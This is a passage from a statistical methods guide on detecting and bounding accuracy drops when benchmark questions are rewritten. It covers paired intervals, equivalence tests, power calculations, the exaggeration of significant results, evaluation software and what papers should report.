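A mathematics competition may have only 30 questions. If a model answers 6 of them correctly only in their original form and 2 only in their rewritten form, its accuracy drops by 13.3 points. The Bonett-Price interval for this drop runs from −6.4 to 31.4 points. Reporting the interval is more informative than reporting that the drop is not significant.

More variants and repeated runs help here too, but only up to a point. If the true drop has a variance of 0.05 between templates, an evaluator with 30 templates can't reliably detect an average drop below about 11 points in similar questions, however many runs they do. This limit doesn't apply to a claim about these 30 questions alone.

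**Pooling models**, or averaging each template's drop over several models, reduces variance less when the models' drops are correlated. If the per-template drops of any two models have a correlation of 0.2, averaging 18 models reduces the variance only as much as averaging four uncorrelated ones would.

Pooling tasks, such as five years of the same competition, would give 150 questions. But older questions have had more time to enter training data, so the drop may differ between years. The evaluator should show the drop for each year next to the pooled figure.

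**Choosing questions the model sometimes gets right** saves money, because fewer are needed to detect a drop. Suppose a weak model has a 50% chance on each of 50 questions and no chance on the other 450, and rewriting the questions halves its chances. Its accuracy falls from 5% to 2.5% on all 500 questions and from 50% to 25% on the 50. Both drops are the same number of standard errors, so 50 pairs give about the same power as 500. Kübler and colleagues derived this result for comparisons of two models, and cut the MMLU-Pro benchmark by almost half while keeping most of the questions whose results changed.

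Keeping only some of 30 questions adds no statistical power by itself, but it frees runs for the questions that remain. Selecting from a large archive can replace questions that are too hard to show a drop with ones that can show it. The selection has to use separate data, such as other models' results, to avoid regression to the mean. The measured drop then applies only to questions of the selected kind.

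### Showing that a drop is small

Finding no significant drop doesn't show that any drop is small. The 30-question test found no significant drop, but a drop of 25 points would also fit its data, so the test can't put a useful upper limit on the drop.

An equivalence test addresses the second claim. The evaluator chooses a margin, x, before seeing the results, and tests the hypothesis that the true drop is x or more. The test rejects that hypothesis at the 5% level exactly when the upper end of the 90% interval is below x. To rule out a rise of x or more as well, the evaluator adds a second test in the other direction, and the whole 90% interval must lie between −x and x. The primer *Equivalence Tests* describes this procedure, known as two one-sided tests. For paired answers, the evaluator can use Tango's interval with 1.645 in place of 1.96. This interval matches a standard test for such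 data, according to *Assessing non-inferiority for binary matched-pairs data with missing values*.

A small test can't show that an accuracy drop is within a narrow margin, even if the model gives the same result on both questions in every pair. With 30 such pairs, the 90% interval still extends to 8.3 points. With 52 it extends to 4.9 points, and keeping it within a 2-point margin takes at least 133 pairs.

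If the true drop is zero, ruling out a drop of x with 80% power takes about 6.18 × f/x² pairs, where f is the fraction of pairs that are discordant. With 15% discordant pairs and a 5-point margin, that is about 370 pairs. If the true drop is 2 points, it is only 3 points below the margin, and the number rises to about 1,030.

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, uses this formula to plan comparisons between compressed models and their originals, and lists 1,184 questions for a 2-point margin on GSM8K. Singh describes this as giving 80% power for the two-sided claim, but it does so only for a claim in one direction. For both directions the power is about 60%, and reaching 80% would take about 1,640 questions. (The correct calculation replaces 0.84 with 1.28, as *Adapting power calculations to include a superiority margin* does.)

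Many published comparisons are too small to establish either a difference or equivalence. Singh examined 1,398 comparisons of community-made compressed models with their originals and found that 69% showed neither a significant difference nor equivalence within 2 points. In a separate audit of 16 published claims that compression did no noticeable harm, none stated an equivalence margin in advance.

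A drop can also be statistically significant but small. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, compared the two languages on 900 pairs of puzzles. Four of 12 models showed a significant difference, but none of these differences exceeded 4.8 points, and all 12 models passed an equivalence test with a 10-point margin. The 12 exclude models at the floor, which could pass a test for drops simply because their accuracy has little room to fall. The margin for a weak model should therefore be well below its baseline accuracy.

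### Why significant drops are often exaggerated

When a test has low power, a drop usually reaches significance only if chance has enlarged it. With 52 pairs, the mid-p version of McNemar's test requires a net loss of at least five problems, or 9.6 points. If the true drop is 5 points, every significant drop is therefore at least 1.9 times the true value. With that true drop and 15% discordant pairs, the result is a significant drop only about 12% of the time, and the significant drops average almost 14 points.

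Card and colleagues calculated a similar effect for two models that differ by 2 points and agree on 90% of 500 questions. Power is about 25%, and significant differences are 1.9 times too large on average. At very low power, even the direction of a significant difference becomes unreliable. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) cites an example by Andrew Gelman and John Carlin with 6% power, where significant results overstate the effect by a factor of 9.7 on average and 24% of them have the wrong sign.

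If researchers publish mainly significant drops, readers will see mostly exaggerated ones. A follow-up designed to detect the 14-point drop would use about 60 pairs and would probably miss the true drop of 5 points. Its failure would look like evidence against the first study, even though both tested the same real effect. Designing the follow-up to detect the smallest drop that would matter is safer.

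### Software

*evalci*, released in July 2026, is a Python library that calculates Wilson, Clopper-Pearson and bootstrap intervals, paired tests, corrections for multiple comparisons and intervals that resample whole groups of questions. Its McNemar test is exact below 25 discordant pairs and uses a continuity correction otherwise, but Fagerland and colleagues advise against both versions. Its standard sample-size formula assumes independent sets. For a fall from 50% to 45%, such a formula gives about 1,560 questions in each set, while a paired comparison needs 470 pairs if 15% of them are discordant. The library also has a simulation option that allows for shared difficulty. None of its six main functions is an equivalence test, but an evaluator can compare the interval the library reports with a margin.

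*paired-eval*, another Python library from 2026, calculates sample sizes from the expected shares of wins and losses. It also separates non-significant results that rule out a stated effect from uninformative ones. Its verdicts need checking when a test has repeated runs. In its own demonstration, all eight discordant results come from two tasks, yet the verdict is "significant". Counting every run separately gives a p-value of 0.008, while treating each task as one unit gives 0.51, which is the right value for a conclusion about new tasks.

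The free program G*Power has a McNemar option for planning sample size. *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* lists its inputs as the significance level, the power, the share of discordant pairs and the ratio of the two kinds of discordant pair. For a 5-point drop with 15% discordant pairs, losses make up 10% of all pairs and gains 5%, so the ratio is 2.

### What to publish

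To redo a paired analysis with one variant per original, readers need four counts for each model: the number of pairs in which it solved both questions, only the original, only the variant, and neither.

With several variants, the counts still fit in a small table. For five variants and one run of each question, a paper can list how many templates had from zero to five variants solved, with separate counts for templates whose original was solved and templates whose original was failed. From these twelve numbers, readers can calculate both accuracies, the t interval, the template bootstrap and the one-against-many test.

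A paper should also give:

- the number of originals, matched originals, variants per template and runs per question
- the rules for excluding questions, and how many refusals and unreadable answers there were
- the temperature, the prompt and the method of extracting answers
- the test, the significance level and any equivalence margin, with a note of which ones the researchers fixed in advance

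The method of extracting answers can matter more than the rewriting. Singh changed only this step for one model on GSM8K, and the model's measured accuracy rose from 23.2% to 56.6%.

The best option is a file of every result, labelled by model, template, variant and run, which also lets readers pool models. The labels have to match across conditions so that results can be paired. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) compared two conditions and had 5,000 results available for pairing, but did not link them. Its equivalence test therefore uses three run-level averages per condition, and the paper describes its conclusion as only suggestive.
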